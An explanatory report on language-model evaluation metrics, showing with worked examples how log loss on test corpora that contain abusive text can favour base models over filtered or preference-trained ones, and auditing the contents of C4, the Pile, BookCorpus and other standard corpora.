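# What the Content of Evaluation Corpora Rewards in Language Models

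## Scoring language models on text they have not seen

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Researchers test such models partly by measuring how well they predict writing that was not used in their training. Much of that writing comes from the web, including its insults and slurs. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) reported in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* that models they had trained on filtered text did worse on standard tests. They found hate speech in one of those tests and warned that existing benchmarks might inadvertently reward models that are more likely to write harmful text.

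### Log loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. The model then predicts the next token by using the tokens so far to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually came next get more probability. This idea is decades older than ChatGPT (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023, *Language Models*). To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the program samples directly from these probabilities, the probability that determines a model's score on a token is also the chance that the model would have written that token at that point.

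Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities over the N tokens of a text:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log loss. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, gives the usual way to picture it: a model that puts equal probability on 100 words has a perplexity of 100. Bits per byte takes the same total loss, converts it to bits and divides by the length of the text in bytes, B (an English letter or a space takes up one byte):

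$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B}\times\frac{\text{log loss}}{\ln 2}$$

Suppose a model is given the word "Please" and the text continues "close the door", which the tokenizer splits into three tokens, each with its leading space.

| Token | Bytes | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | 6 | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |
| the | 4 | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 |
| door | 5 | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 |
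| Whole text | 15 | 1/64 | 4.159 | 6 |

The log loss is 4.159 / 3 = 1.386 nats, the perplexity is 4, and the text takes 6 / 15 = 0.4 bits per byte.

Suppose the text is "close the damn door". A model that gives "damn" a probability of 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits on that word. A model whose training text contained no swearing might give it a probability of 1/1,024, for a loss of 10 bits. The formula does not account for whether the word was worth predicting.

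That only partly answers the opening question. As Goodman notes, the lowest possible perplexity on any source of text belongs to the "true" model of that source, the one whose probabilities match how the text actually runs. On a corpus that contains abuse, the best-scoring model gives abuse the same probability as its frequency in the corpus, in the same contexts. Giving it more would worsen the score, because probabilities sum to one and the excess would be taken from civil words. A model can also give an insult a high probability in the middle of a hostile forum thread and a tiny one in reply to a polite request. The score rewards fit to the corpus, so where the corpus is abusive, a model that fits it well is also likely to write abuse.

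### Why the tokenizer matters

Perplexities from different tokenizers are not comparable. Suppose a second tokenizer cuts "door" into "do" and "or", and its model gives the whole text the same probability as before, 1/64. The total loss is still 4.159 nats, but it is now averaged over four tokens, so the log loss falls to 1.040 and the perplexity from 4 to 2.83. The second model predicts the text no better than the first. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of comparisons across languages, describes an extreme case in which a tokenizer that was not trained on a script splits it into many tiny units, and the perplexity drops even though the model has learned nothing of the language. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes the same bias as a handicap for tokenizers that produce short sequences.

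Bits per byte stays at 0.4 in both cases because the byte count depends only on the text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that the metric can still depend on the tokenizer, although many researchers treat it as independent for this reason. In the paper's example, a model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, so its loss on every token is the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 65,536 entries that is 16 bits per token, so the three tokens above total 48 bits, or 3.2 bits per byte. With 1,024 entries it is 10 bits per token, and if the smaller vocabulary needs four tokens for the same text, the total is 40 bits, or 2.67 bits per byte. The second model gets a better score even though neither has learned anything.

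The cleanest remedy is to give every compared model the same vocabulary, and to use bits per byte only where that is impossible. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) do this for their test collection, Paloma, in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*. A developer who trains two models to test a filter can easily follow this rule.

### Held-out corpora and benchmarks

A held-out corpus is text that the developer keeps out of training and uses to compute log loss. *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes a current example, the small validation set from the training of the open model OLMo 3. It contains 18,523 documents from sources including web crawls, books, academic papers, Reddit, program code and Wikipedia. Keeping test text out of the training data takes some effort because copies of a web page may appear there under other addresses. Magnusson and colleagues remove every training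 document that shares a paragraph with the test text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In some benchmarks the model writes out an answer, and then a program compares it with a reference, runs it as code, or passes it to another model for a grade. Multiple-choice benchmarks often work differently. The model writes nothing, and the tester computes how likely each answer is as a continuation of the question. For a question *x* and an answer *a* made up of tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the score is

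$$\ell(a) = \sum_{j}\ln p(a_j \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

Each answer's score is calculated like log loss, but without the averaging or the minus sign. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice, and accuracy is the share of questions on which that choice is right.

Details of the set-up matter, and Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three formats in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* In the cloze format, the model gets only the question, and the tester scores the full text of each answer. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the answers under letters, and the tester scores the letters. In the hybrid format, the prompt lists the answers without letters, and the tester scores their text.

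Scoring the full text of answers favors short ones, because each additional token lowers the total log-probability. Schaeffer and Koyejo use the example of a school science question about which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system. If a model's negative log-likelihood is 10 bits for "breathing mask" and 9 for "lead apron", raw likelihood favors the apron. Dividing by length in bytes, including the leading spaces, favors the mask, which gets 0.67 bits per byte (10/15) against 0.82 (9/11) for the apron. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes this correction and another, which subtracts the answer's log-likelihood without the question.

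Even when accuracy and log loss come from the same probabilities, they can move apart. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of the right answer in order to show where. If each option has a single wording, and F stands for the event that the response is one of the listed options,

$$-\ln p(\text{right answer} \mid x) = -\ln p(F \mid x) - \ln p(\text{right answer} \mid F, x)$$

The first term on the right is the model's loss on answering with any of the options at all, and the second is its loss on picking the right one among them. Accuracy on raw likelihoods depends only on the second term. A model that puts most of its probability on a polite full sentence, rather than on the bare words "breathing mask", has a large first term but may lose no accuracy.

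All of this requires the model's probabilities. Biderman and colleagues point out that many companies that sell access to their models over the internet do not return these probabilities. Outsiders can then test only the text those models generate.

### Filtering the data, or training on preferences

A base model is one that has only learned to predict text. In this report, an aligned model is one that developers have made better behaved by either of the two main methods.

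The crudest way to filter training data is with a word blocklist, which drops every document that contains a listed word. It catches pages full of slurs but misses hateful pages that avoid them. It also removes harmless pages that quote or discuss the listed words, and Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that blocklists remove a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities.

A classifier filter is more discriminating. People, or a large model, label a sample of documents as wanted or unwanted. A smaller model learns from these labels and scores the whole corpus, and the developer removes everything that scores above a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, apply the method to individual tokens as well as whole documents. They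 either exclude the flagged tokens from the training loss or replace them with a placeholder. Ngo and colleagues used likelihood as the filter. They appended a hateful sentence they had written to an excerpt from each document and dropped the document if a pretrained model rated the sentence a likely continuation. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety.

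The other way comes after pretraining. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the result is a preference-trained model.

Data filtering and preference training should affect log loss differently. A filtered model is still trained to match a corpus, but one with pieces missing, so its extra loss should be concentrated on those pieces. Preference training instead moves the model's probabilities towards answers that people like, which need not resemble any existing body of text. Most of the base model's knowledge remains, which is why Rathi and Radford regard this kind of training as easy to bypass and prefer to intervene in the data.

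### What a toxicity score is

Most studies of abusive text measure it with the Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It gives a short text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. Unlike log loss, which rates a prediction, a toxicity score rates a piece of text, regardless of who or what wrote it. A researcher can score a model's output, its training data or the test corpus, and these are three separate measurements.

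Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that a Perspective score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance that a reader would object. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) explains the score as roughly that kind of probability, and Ngo and colleagues call the scores calibrated, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have the stronger argument because Jigsaw's own documentation supports it. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half not, a mix unlike any real corpus. A higher score also does not mean worse abuse or more agreement among readers.

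They also object that the service scores a text without information about who is speaking to whom, so it cannot distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack. It too often rates African-American English and mentions of gay identity as toxic. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, so scores from different years may not match. The developers, under the name Conversation AI, advised against using the tool for automated moderation because it made too many errors.

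Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service and found 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to grade language models. When the same tool filters the data and grades the model, researchers cannot tell from the grades what the filter wrongly removed. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to recompute the old scores.

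### Where held-out loss survives

Companies now advertise their models with benchmark results, and held-out loss is used mainly during development. It matters most in scaling studies, where researchers train a series of small models, extrapolate to a large one, and so need a measure that changes smoothly. Accuracy on a question stays at zero until the right answer becomes the most probable one, while log loss falls with every small gain in that answer's probability. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) relies on held-out loss for this reason. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) applies log loss to benchmarks where small models would score close to chance, reporting the bits per byte of the reference answer.

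Comparisons of training data differ in whether they rely mainly on held-out loss or on benchmarks. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which compares ways of altering a limited supply of text, uses held-out loss as its main measure and benchmark accuracy as corroboration. Qian and colleagues start from a routine in which a developer trains a small model on each candidate data set and picks the data set whose model does best on benchmarks.

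In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian technology company Yandex first fitted its scaling laws to loss on held-out training documents, the conventional choice. It then switched to web pages, code and benchmark data, and judged validation sets by how well loss on them agreed with benchmark scores, so that the loss could serve as a proxy for those scores.

Researchers who evaluate data filters split the held-out text by what the filter was meant to do, which makes their use of held-out loss directly relevant to aligned models. Rathi and Radford, aiming to remove medical knowledge, use separate held-out sets of medical articles, biology articles (the closest subject worth preserving), and unrelated academic writing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also reports separate losses for material to forget and material to retain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data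 Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same design to models of protein sequences, testing viral and non-viral sequences separately.

In these studies, a higher loss on the removed subject is a success. This intended penalty is the part of a worse score that comes from text or knowledge the developer meant the model to lack. A higher loss on the retained text is a collateral penalty, which reflects harmless ability the model lost along with the removed subject. An ordinary held-out corpus doesn't separate the two kinds of text, so its average loss combines both penalties.

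## How the mix of text in a test set decides which model wins

How much each penalty counts in that average depends on how much of each kind of text the test set contains. To see why, suppose the test text follows a distribution Q. In a given context, the next token is *x* with probability Q(x), and a model gives it the probability p(x). The model's expected log loss is

$$L(Q,p) = -\sum_x Q(x)\ln p(x)$$

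Adding and subtracting the sum of Q(x) ln Q(x) splits this into two terms:

$$L(Q,p) = \underbrace{-\sum_x Q(x)\ln Q(x)}_{H(Q)} + \underbrace{\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{p(x)}}_{D(Q\,\|\,p)}$$

H(Q), the entropy of Q, is the unpredictability of the text itself and is the same for every model. D(Q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match Q exactly. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes it as the extra bits needed to compress the text with a code built for the wrong distribution.

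When two models are tested on the same text, their scores therefore differ only because of their divergence from Q, so Goodman's "true" model, which reproduces Q, gets the best possible score. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states the result for each context separately. After "The food was", for example, the optimal model gives "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" the probabilities each has in the corpus.

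In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) scored 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public training corpus, and estimated the entropy of the text at about 0.71 bits per byte. The median divergence between a fine-tuned model (one with further training on chosen data) and its base model was 0.40 bits per byte. Copies of one small model that differed only in their random starting point were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. These divergences compare models with each other rather than with the text, so they are not differences in loss, but they show that fine-tuning can change a model's predictions substantially.

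### Honest forecasts and bad behavior

Statisticians call log loss a proper scoring rule. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) traces the idea to weather forecasting and defines a proper rule as one under which forecasters minimize their expected penalty by announcing what they believe. A forecaster who expects rain with probability 0.1 but announces 0.01 does worse on average than if they had announced 0.1. This property suits a test of prediction because no model can improve its expected score by reporting probabilities that differ from its estimates.

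A language model's predictions also determine what it writes. A developer who wants the model to insult people less often than people insult each other therefore wants p to differ from Q, and the divergence term worsens the model's score when they differ.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured the general ability of small models by their divergence from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on 4,096 samples of GPT-3's text. They warn that this measure favors models trained like GPT-3, without any constraint for alignment, because such constraints can shift a model's probabilities without affecting its performance on tasks. In their most successful method, they labeled each training sentence as good or bad and then requested good text at generation. This cut the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with benchmark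 results comparable to those of ordinary training.

Log loss is also local, meaning it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. According to *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), every rule that is both proper and local is equivalent to log loss. Suppose two models each give "thanks" a probability of 0.9, and "thanks" is the next word. They get the same loss, even if one put the remaining 0.1 on "cheers" and the other put it on a slur. The Brier score, a proper rule based on squared errors, uses the whole distribution, but it penalizes probability on a slur no more than the same probability on any other wrong word.

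A model can score well even if most of its output is terrible. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) repeats an argument by van den Oord and Dambre about a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1 percent of the time and a dreadful one 99 percent. The mixture gives any item at least a hundredth of the probability the excellent model gives it, so its loss is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, higher per item. The paper's items are images, but the bound also holds for documents, and over 1,000 tokens it comes to less than 0.005 nats per token. Nobody would build such a model on purpose, but a low loss on civil text still doesn't guarantee civil output.

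### Weights and gaps

Real test sets mix several kinds of text. If stratum *k* has weight *w*ₖ, the weights add up to one, and a model's loss on that stratum is *L*ₖ, then the overall loss is the weighted sum. The gap between an aligned model and a base model is therefore the weighted sum of their gaps:

$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k \qquad\qquad \Delta = \sum_k w_k \Delta_k, \quad \Delta_k = L_k^{\text{aligned}} - L_k^{\text{base}}$$

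A positive Δ means that the aligned model did worse. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, use the same sum to find the proportions of web text, code, books and other training data that minimize the weighted loss. The best training mix therefore depends on the test weights, and a developer who tunes training data against a test set fits the model to that set's weights.

A stratum of weight *w* can reverse the ranking of two models only if the gap between them on that stratum is more than (1 − *w*)/*w* times the opposite gap on the rest of the test. That multiple is 9 for a stratum that makes up 10 percent of the test and 99 for one that makes up 1 percent. When a benchmark is scored by accuracy, a 1 percent stratum can move the total by at most one percentage point, but log loss has no such limit.

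In an extreme case, a model that Magnusson and colleagues trained on C4, a filtered web crawl, had a perplexity of 391,171 (12.9 nats) on papers from one collection and 14 (2.6 nats) on academic papers from another. The papers it predicted badly were full of typesetting code, and the researchers suspect that C4's filters had removed all such text. A 10-nat gap on 1 percent of a test adds 0.1 nats to the overall loss. For comparison, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports two architecture changes that each lowered loss by about 0.02, and Yandex adopted both.

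The choice of text can change how models rank. When Yandex ranked its trial models by loss on held-out training documents, the ranking agreed only 42 percent with the ranking by average benchmark score. Agreement was 94 percent with a validation set of selected code, 93 percent with benchmark data and 87 percent with web pages. Yandex had chosen the code for its agreement with programming benchmarks, so some of the code's higher agreement comes from that selection. Changing the validation set also raised the predicted best learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) from 0.00051 to about 0.00082.

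Leaving a stratum out gives it a weight of zero, which can matter more than any moderate change of weights. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compares nine configurations of methods for choosing training problems in mathematics, logic and science. The rankings from a mostly mathematical set of six benchmarks and a balanced set of twelve were negatively correlated (−0.33). When all twelve benchmarks were included, it hardly mattered whether they were weighted by benchmark or by number of questions, and both rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with the balanced one. With only nine configurations, the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

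### Civil replies and insults

In the simplest example, a message has two possible replies, one civil and one insulting. A base model gives the civil reply a probability of 0.90 and the insult 0.10, while an aligned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The base model's loss is 0.105 nats on the civil reply and 2.303 on the insult, while the aligned model's losses are 0.010 and 4.605.

| Insults among test replies | Base model's loss | Aligned model's loss | Better score |
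|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.105 | 0.010 | Aligned |
| 1% | 0.127 | 0.056 | Aligned |
| 4% | 0.193 | 0.194 | Nearly tied |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.470 | Base |

When 10 percent of the replies in the test set are insults, the base model matches the test distribution exactly. Its divergence is zero, so its loss of 0.325 is all entropy, while the aligned model's loss is 0.144 higher. When only 1 percent are insults, the aligned model matches the distribution exactly and has the lower loss.

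The aligned model gains ln(0.99/0.90) = 0.095 nats on each civil reply and loses ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.303 on each insult. If *q* is the share of insults, the two models tie when

$$q \times 2.303 = (1-q)\times 0.095, \qquad q = \frac{0.095}{2.398} \approx 0.040$$

Dawid and Musio note that the difference between two forecasters' divergences is a linear (strictly, affine) function of the test distribution. As the share of insults rises, the gap therefore changes linearly and can cross zero only once.

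The tipping point also falls as the aligned model gives insults less probability. Suppose it gives the insult a probability of one in ten thousand. Its loss on each insult rises to 9.21 nats, but its advantage on each civil reply cannot exceed 0.105 nats, the base model's entire loss on that reply. The base model then wins once insults exceed 1.5 percent of the replies. A model that gave insults zero probability would get an infinite loss from a single one.

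*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies the same two-outcome formula as a problem of confidence. Both models in the example assign the civil reply a higher probability than the alternative, so if each had to pick one reply, they would be right equally often on any test set. They differ only in how high that probability is, and the more confident model has a lower loss only when civil replies are frequent enough in the test text.

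To see how often loss misleads about ability, the researchers trained a small model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps. On strings as short as those in training, copies with lower loss were more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. For a model trained on filtered text, unfiltered web text is also unlike the training data. The analogy is loose, since the bit task has right answers, unlike a forum reply, but it suggests that loss is least reliable as a guide to ability when the test differs most from the training text.

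### Averaging over tokens or over strata

Few developers decide how much insults should count toward a test score, so the averaging method determines their share. Suppose a test set contains 9,000 help-desk replies, none of them insults, and 1,000 forum replies, of which 200 are insults. For simplicity, assume each reply is one token long.

| Method | Weight of the forum | Weight of insults | Base model's loss | Aligned model's loss |
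|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 10% | 2% | 0.149 | 0.102 |
| Average over two strata | 50% | 10% | 0.325 | 0.470 |
| Average over ten strata, with the help desk split into nine departments | 10% | 2% | 0.149 | 0.102 |

The aligned model wins the token average and the base model wins the average over two strata, even though the text and the probabilities are the same. In a token average, each stratum's weight is its share of the collected text. If the compilers had gathered three times as much text from the forum, insults would make up 5 percent of the total and the base model would win the token average too. In an average over strata, the weights depend on how finely someone has labeled the material. Splitting the help desk into departments makes the aligned model win that average too, although the replies are the same.

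Both effects occur in Paloma, the test collection of Magnusson and colleagues. They aimed for at least 100,000 tokens from each of 546 domains, and they note that web-crawl text therefore counts for much less in their token average than in most training corpora. Weighting all domains equally would instead give more weight to sources that happen to be divided into more domains. One source of academic papers with detailed subject labels supplies 167 domains, while a classic set of *Wall Street Journal* articles supplies one. The researchers partly avoid this imbalance by averaging the domains of each source separately.

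It also matters whether one averages perplexities or log losses. The arXiv papers with the perplexity of 391,171 are one of seven domains in their source. If the other six each had a perplexity of 14, the mean perplexity would be about 55,900. Averaging the seven log losses and then converting the result to perplexity would give about 60.

Even within a stratum, averaging the loss over tokens gives most of the weight to common words. In one model that Magnusson and colleagues examined, 5 percent of the vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss. Rare words, including most slurs, appear so seldom that they affect the total only when the loss on them is very large.

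### Three parts of a penalty

Besides the intended and collateral penalties, an aligned model may have a general loss of ability that shows on all text, for instance because filtering left it with less to learn from. To separate the three, divide the test set into target text, which the developer meant the model to lack, neighboring text, which is harmless but resembles the target, and unrelated text. Call their weights *w*_T, *w*_N and *w*_U and their gaps Δ_T, Δ_N and Δ_U. Taking the gap on unrelated text as the general loss, the overall gap is

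$$\Delta = \underbrace{\Delta_U}_{\text{general}} + \underbrace{w_N(\Delta_N-\Delta_U)}_{\text{collateral}} + \underbrace{w_T(\Delta_T-\Delta_U)}_{\text{intended}}$$

Suppose a test set is 2 percent target text, 8 percent neighboring text and 90 percent unrelated text, with gaps of 1.50, 0.10 and 0.01 nats respectively. The overall gap is 0.047 nats, of which 0.030 is intended, 0.007 collateral and 0.010 general. Nearly two thirds of the penalty then comes from the filter working as planned. Doubling the share of target text by replacing unrelated text would double the intended part and leave the other two unchanged.

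The general part can also be negative, as in the civil-reply example, where the aligned model does better on civil text. This could also happen in a filtered model if, as Dai and Zheng's theory suggests, specialized skills compete for a model's limited capacity, so that dropping one subject leaves more room for the others.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) gives an example of an overall score hiding uneven losses of ability in models that developers compress to make them cheaper to run. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the compression methods correctly for financial classification tasks but not for questions involving numbers. One method preserved much of the models' classification ability but destroyed most of their numerical ability.

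Measuring both models' loss on each stratum does separate them. Rathi and Radford come closest to this with their medical, biological and unrelated texts. They also address a weakness of the formula above, which assumes that a generally weaker model's loss is higher by the same number of nats on every stratum, when the gap may be larger on difficult text than on easy text. They therefore convert each loss into the training compute an unfiltered model would need to reach it. A model that was only weaker overall should show a similar slowdown on every stratum.

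For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the intended slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold when the researchers replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, and about 30-fold when they removed whole documents. Token filtering also had a small unintended effect, slightly lowering multiple-choice scores in biology. It didn't affect scores in subjects further from medicine, although multiple-choice accuracy is a coarse measure and could miss a small general loss. The design is circular in one respect, because the researchers cleaned their test texts with the same token-labeling method that had supplied the training labels for their filter. Medical content that the method overlooks could therefore escape both the filter and the test.

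For a toxicity filter, the neighboring stratum should include harmless text that classifiers tend to flag by mistake, such as African-American English and discussions of gay identity. The labels have to come from a source other than the filter. The developer also has to decide which text belongs to the target before seeing the scores, because otherwise they could claim afterwards that any embarrassing loss was intended.

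Two further checks help explain why a filtered model does worse even on text unrelated to what was removed. The first is to train a control model after removing the same amount of text at random. If the control does as badly on unrelated text as the filtered model, the cause is having less data, not which text was removed. The second is to measure accuracy on the unrelated strata. If the loss rises there while accuracy holds, the model may have changed how it spreads its probability without losing any ability. This possibility matters most for preference-trained models.

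## What the standard test corpora contain

In the example of civil replies and insults, the base model performed best once insults made up more than about 4 percent of the test. The best-known test corpora consist of text that was already edited, free to copy or available in bulk. Their compilers did not have such a threshold in mind, and other researchers checked the contents later, if at all.

### Newspapers, encyclopedia articles and novels

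The Penn Treebank is a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989 that linguists annotated for grammar. Perplexity tests use the words without the annotations. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles that editors have marked "Good" or "Featured". Each corpus covers a single, carefully edited register. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on both. Magnusson and colleagues count only about 190,000 tokens in the validation and test parts of the Penn Treebank and 530,000 in those of WikiText-103.

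Text like this probably contains little abuse, so the intended penalty for a toxicity filter should be close to zero. The usual version of the Penn Treebank also replaces uncommon words with a placeholder, so no model has to predict a rare word, whether a technical term or a slur. WikiText-103 comes from Wikipedia, which covers war, crime and sexuality. If a developer removed every training page containing a word on a blocklist, the model could do worse on articles about these subjects, which would be a collateral penalty.

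The One Billion Word Benchmark, released in 2013, consists of shuffled sentences from news websites, but its register varies more than that source suggests. Several of the sentences that Ngo and colleagues quote from it read like readers' comments, including one that calls Democrats scum and another that tells gay people to stay in their closets. Because the sentences are shuffled, the only context a model has is the earlier words of the same sentence. To predict these insults well, it must assign them relatively high probability based on very little context.

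LAMBADA, from 2016, tests whether a model can predict the last word of passages from novels. The passages were selected so that people could guess that word after reading the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. The novels come from BookCorpus, a collection of free self-published books from Smashwords that also became standard training data. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) audited the collection and found only 7,185 different books among the advertised 11,038. It contained little nonfiction. Romance made up 26 percent of the files, compared with 16 percent of all books listed on Smashwords in 2021, and a folder of vampire stories held 600 files.

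Bandy and Vincent also searched the text for words on a public list of "dirty" and "naughty" words. They found 984,028 matching sentences, or 1.3 percent of the total. A sample of these included mild profanity (the sentence "oh, shit." occurs 250 times), pornographic dialogue and hateful slurs. These figures cover the whole collection, and the passages in LAMBADA may well be cleaner. Only the last word of each passage is scored, so an obscenity elsewhere affects the score only by changing the context.

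### C4 and what its blocklist removed

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a regular scrape of the public web. Its compilers at Google dropped lines without closing punctuation, very short pages, and pages that a program did not recognize as English. They also removed every page with a word on the list that Bandy and Vincent later used. The validation set went through the same filters as the training text, so audits of C4 apply to both.

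In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the largest source of text in the C4 corpus was Google's patent site, followed by sites such as Wikipedia and major newspapers. Some of the patents are machine translations. About half of the pages they sampled came from servers in the United States. India, with one of the largest English-speaking populations, supplied 3.4 percent as many pages as the US.

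Dodge and colleagues also rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8 percent, but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, as expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a document. When the researchers grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31 percent fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Some of those documents may have been hateful, which was also a reason for removal, but many were not. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a small sample and judged that 22 percent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor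 sexual.

The effect on dialects was larger still. Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to its most probable variety of English, using a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and census data on the places they came from. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents in African-American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 percent of those in White-aligned English. African-American English made up 0.07 percent of the remaining documents.

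Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, got the same 0.07 percent with the same classifier, then asked three native speakers of African-American English to check a sample. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of documents to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier can also miss dialect in documents written mostly in mainstream English, so the exact share is unknown, though it is certainly tiny. At a share of 0.07 percent, a filter that raised a model's loss on African-American English by one nat per token would raise its overall loss on C4 by only 0.0007 nats, assuming the documents were of average length.

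Abusive text is also scarce. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports that 0.6 percent of C4 documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity on the Perspective API, compared with 4.3 percent of GPT-2's training documents, a figure taken from earlier work by Gehman and colleagues. C4 should therefore be among the web corpora described here that least disadvantage a model trained without toxic text. Any probability that a base model assigns to listed words is wasted on C4, because the compilers removed every document that contained one.

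### The Pile

The Pile's compilers wanted variety, and *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) describes 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. These include academic papers, patents, court opinions, program code, film subtitles, emails from the energy company Enron, chat logs from a software help channel and a newer version of BookCorpus that is 18 percent romance. The datasheet adds that nobody could practically check every text.

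In *The Pile* (2021), Gao, Biderman and colleagues tested models trained on about 40 gigabytes of text from each of three collections, after removing text that overlapped with the tests. One of the collections, CC-100, is a cleaned version of Common Crawl.

| Training text | Pile, bits per byte | WikiText, perplexity | LAMBADA, perplexity | LAMBADA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.943 | 5.59 | 12.78 | 50.1% |
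| CC-100 | 1.329 | 8.27 | 11.78 | 49.7% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 1.128 | 11.75 | 19.84 | 43.8% |

The Pile-trained model did best on the Pile. The model trained on the cleaned crawl did much better than the one trained on the other crawl on encyclopedia articles and novels, but worse on the Pile. The cleaning had probably removed code, mathematics and other irregular text, which the Pile contains a lot of, so whether the cleaning looks like an improvement depends on the test.

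Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched ten large corpora for duplicates and toxic language. More than 60 percent of the documents in the Pile have an exact copy elsewhere in it, because its compilers deliberately repeated some sources. The compilers also removed duplicates from only two of the 22 sources before setting aside the test set. The Pile's training data may therefore include parts of its test set.

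### Listed words and harmful text

Elazar and colleagues measured toxic language in two ways. They counted documents that contained any word from a lexicon of possibly offensive terms, and separately counted documents in which a classifier flagged at least one sentence. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran similar checks on a sample of nearly six million English pages from Common Crawl. The published shares of toxic text vary widely, partly because they rest on different definitions.

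| Text | What counts | Share | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word test set | Sentence with a blocklisted word | 2.3% | Ngo and colleagues |
| BookCorpus | Sentence with a word on C4's blocklist | 1.3% | Bandy and Vincent |
| C4 | Document scoring 0.5 or more for toxicity | 0.6% | Welbl and colleagues |
| C4 | Document with a flagged sentence | 5.75% | Elazar and colleagues |
| C4 | Document with a word in the lexicon | 0.01% | Elazar and colleagues |
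| GPT-2's training text | Document scoring 0.5 or more for toxicity | 4.3% | Gehman and colleagues |
| The Pile | Document with a flagged sentence | 8.27% | Elazar and colleagues |
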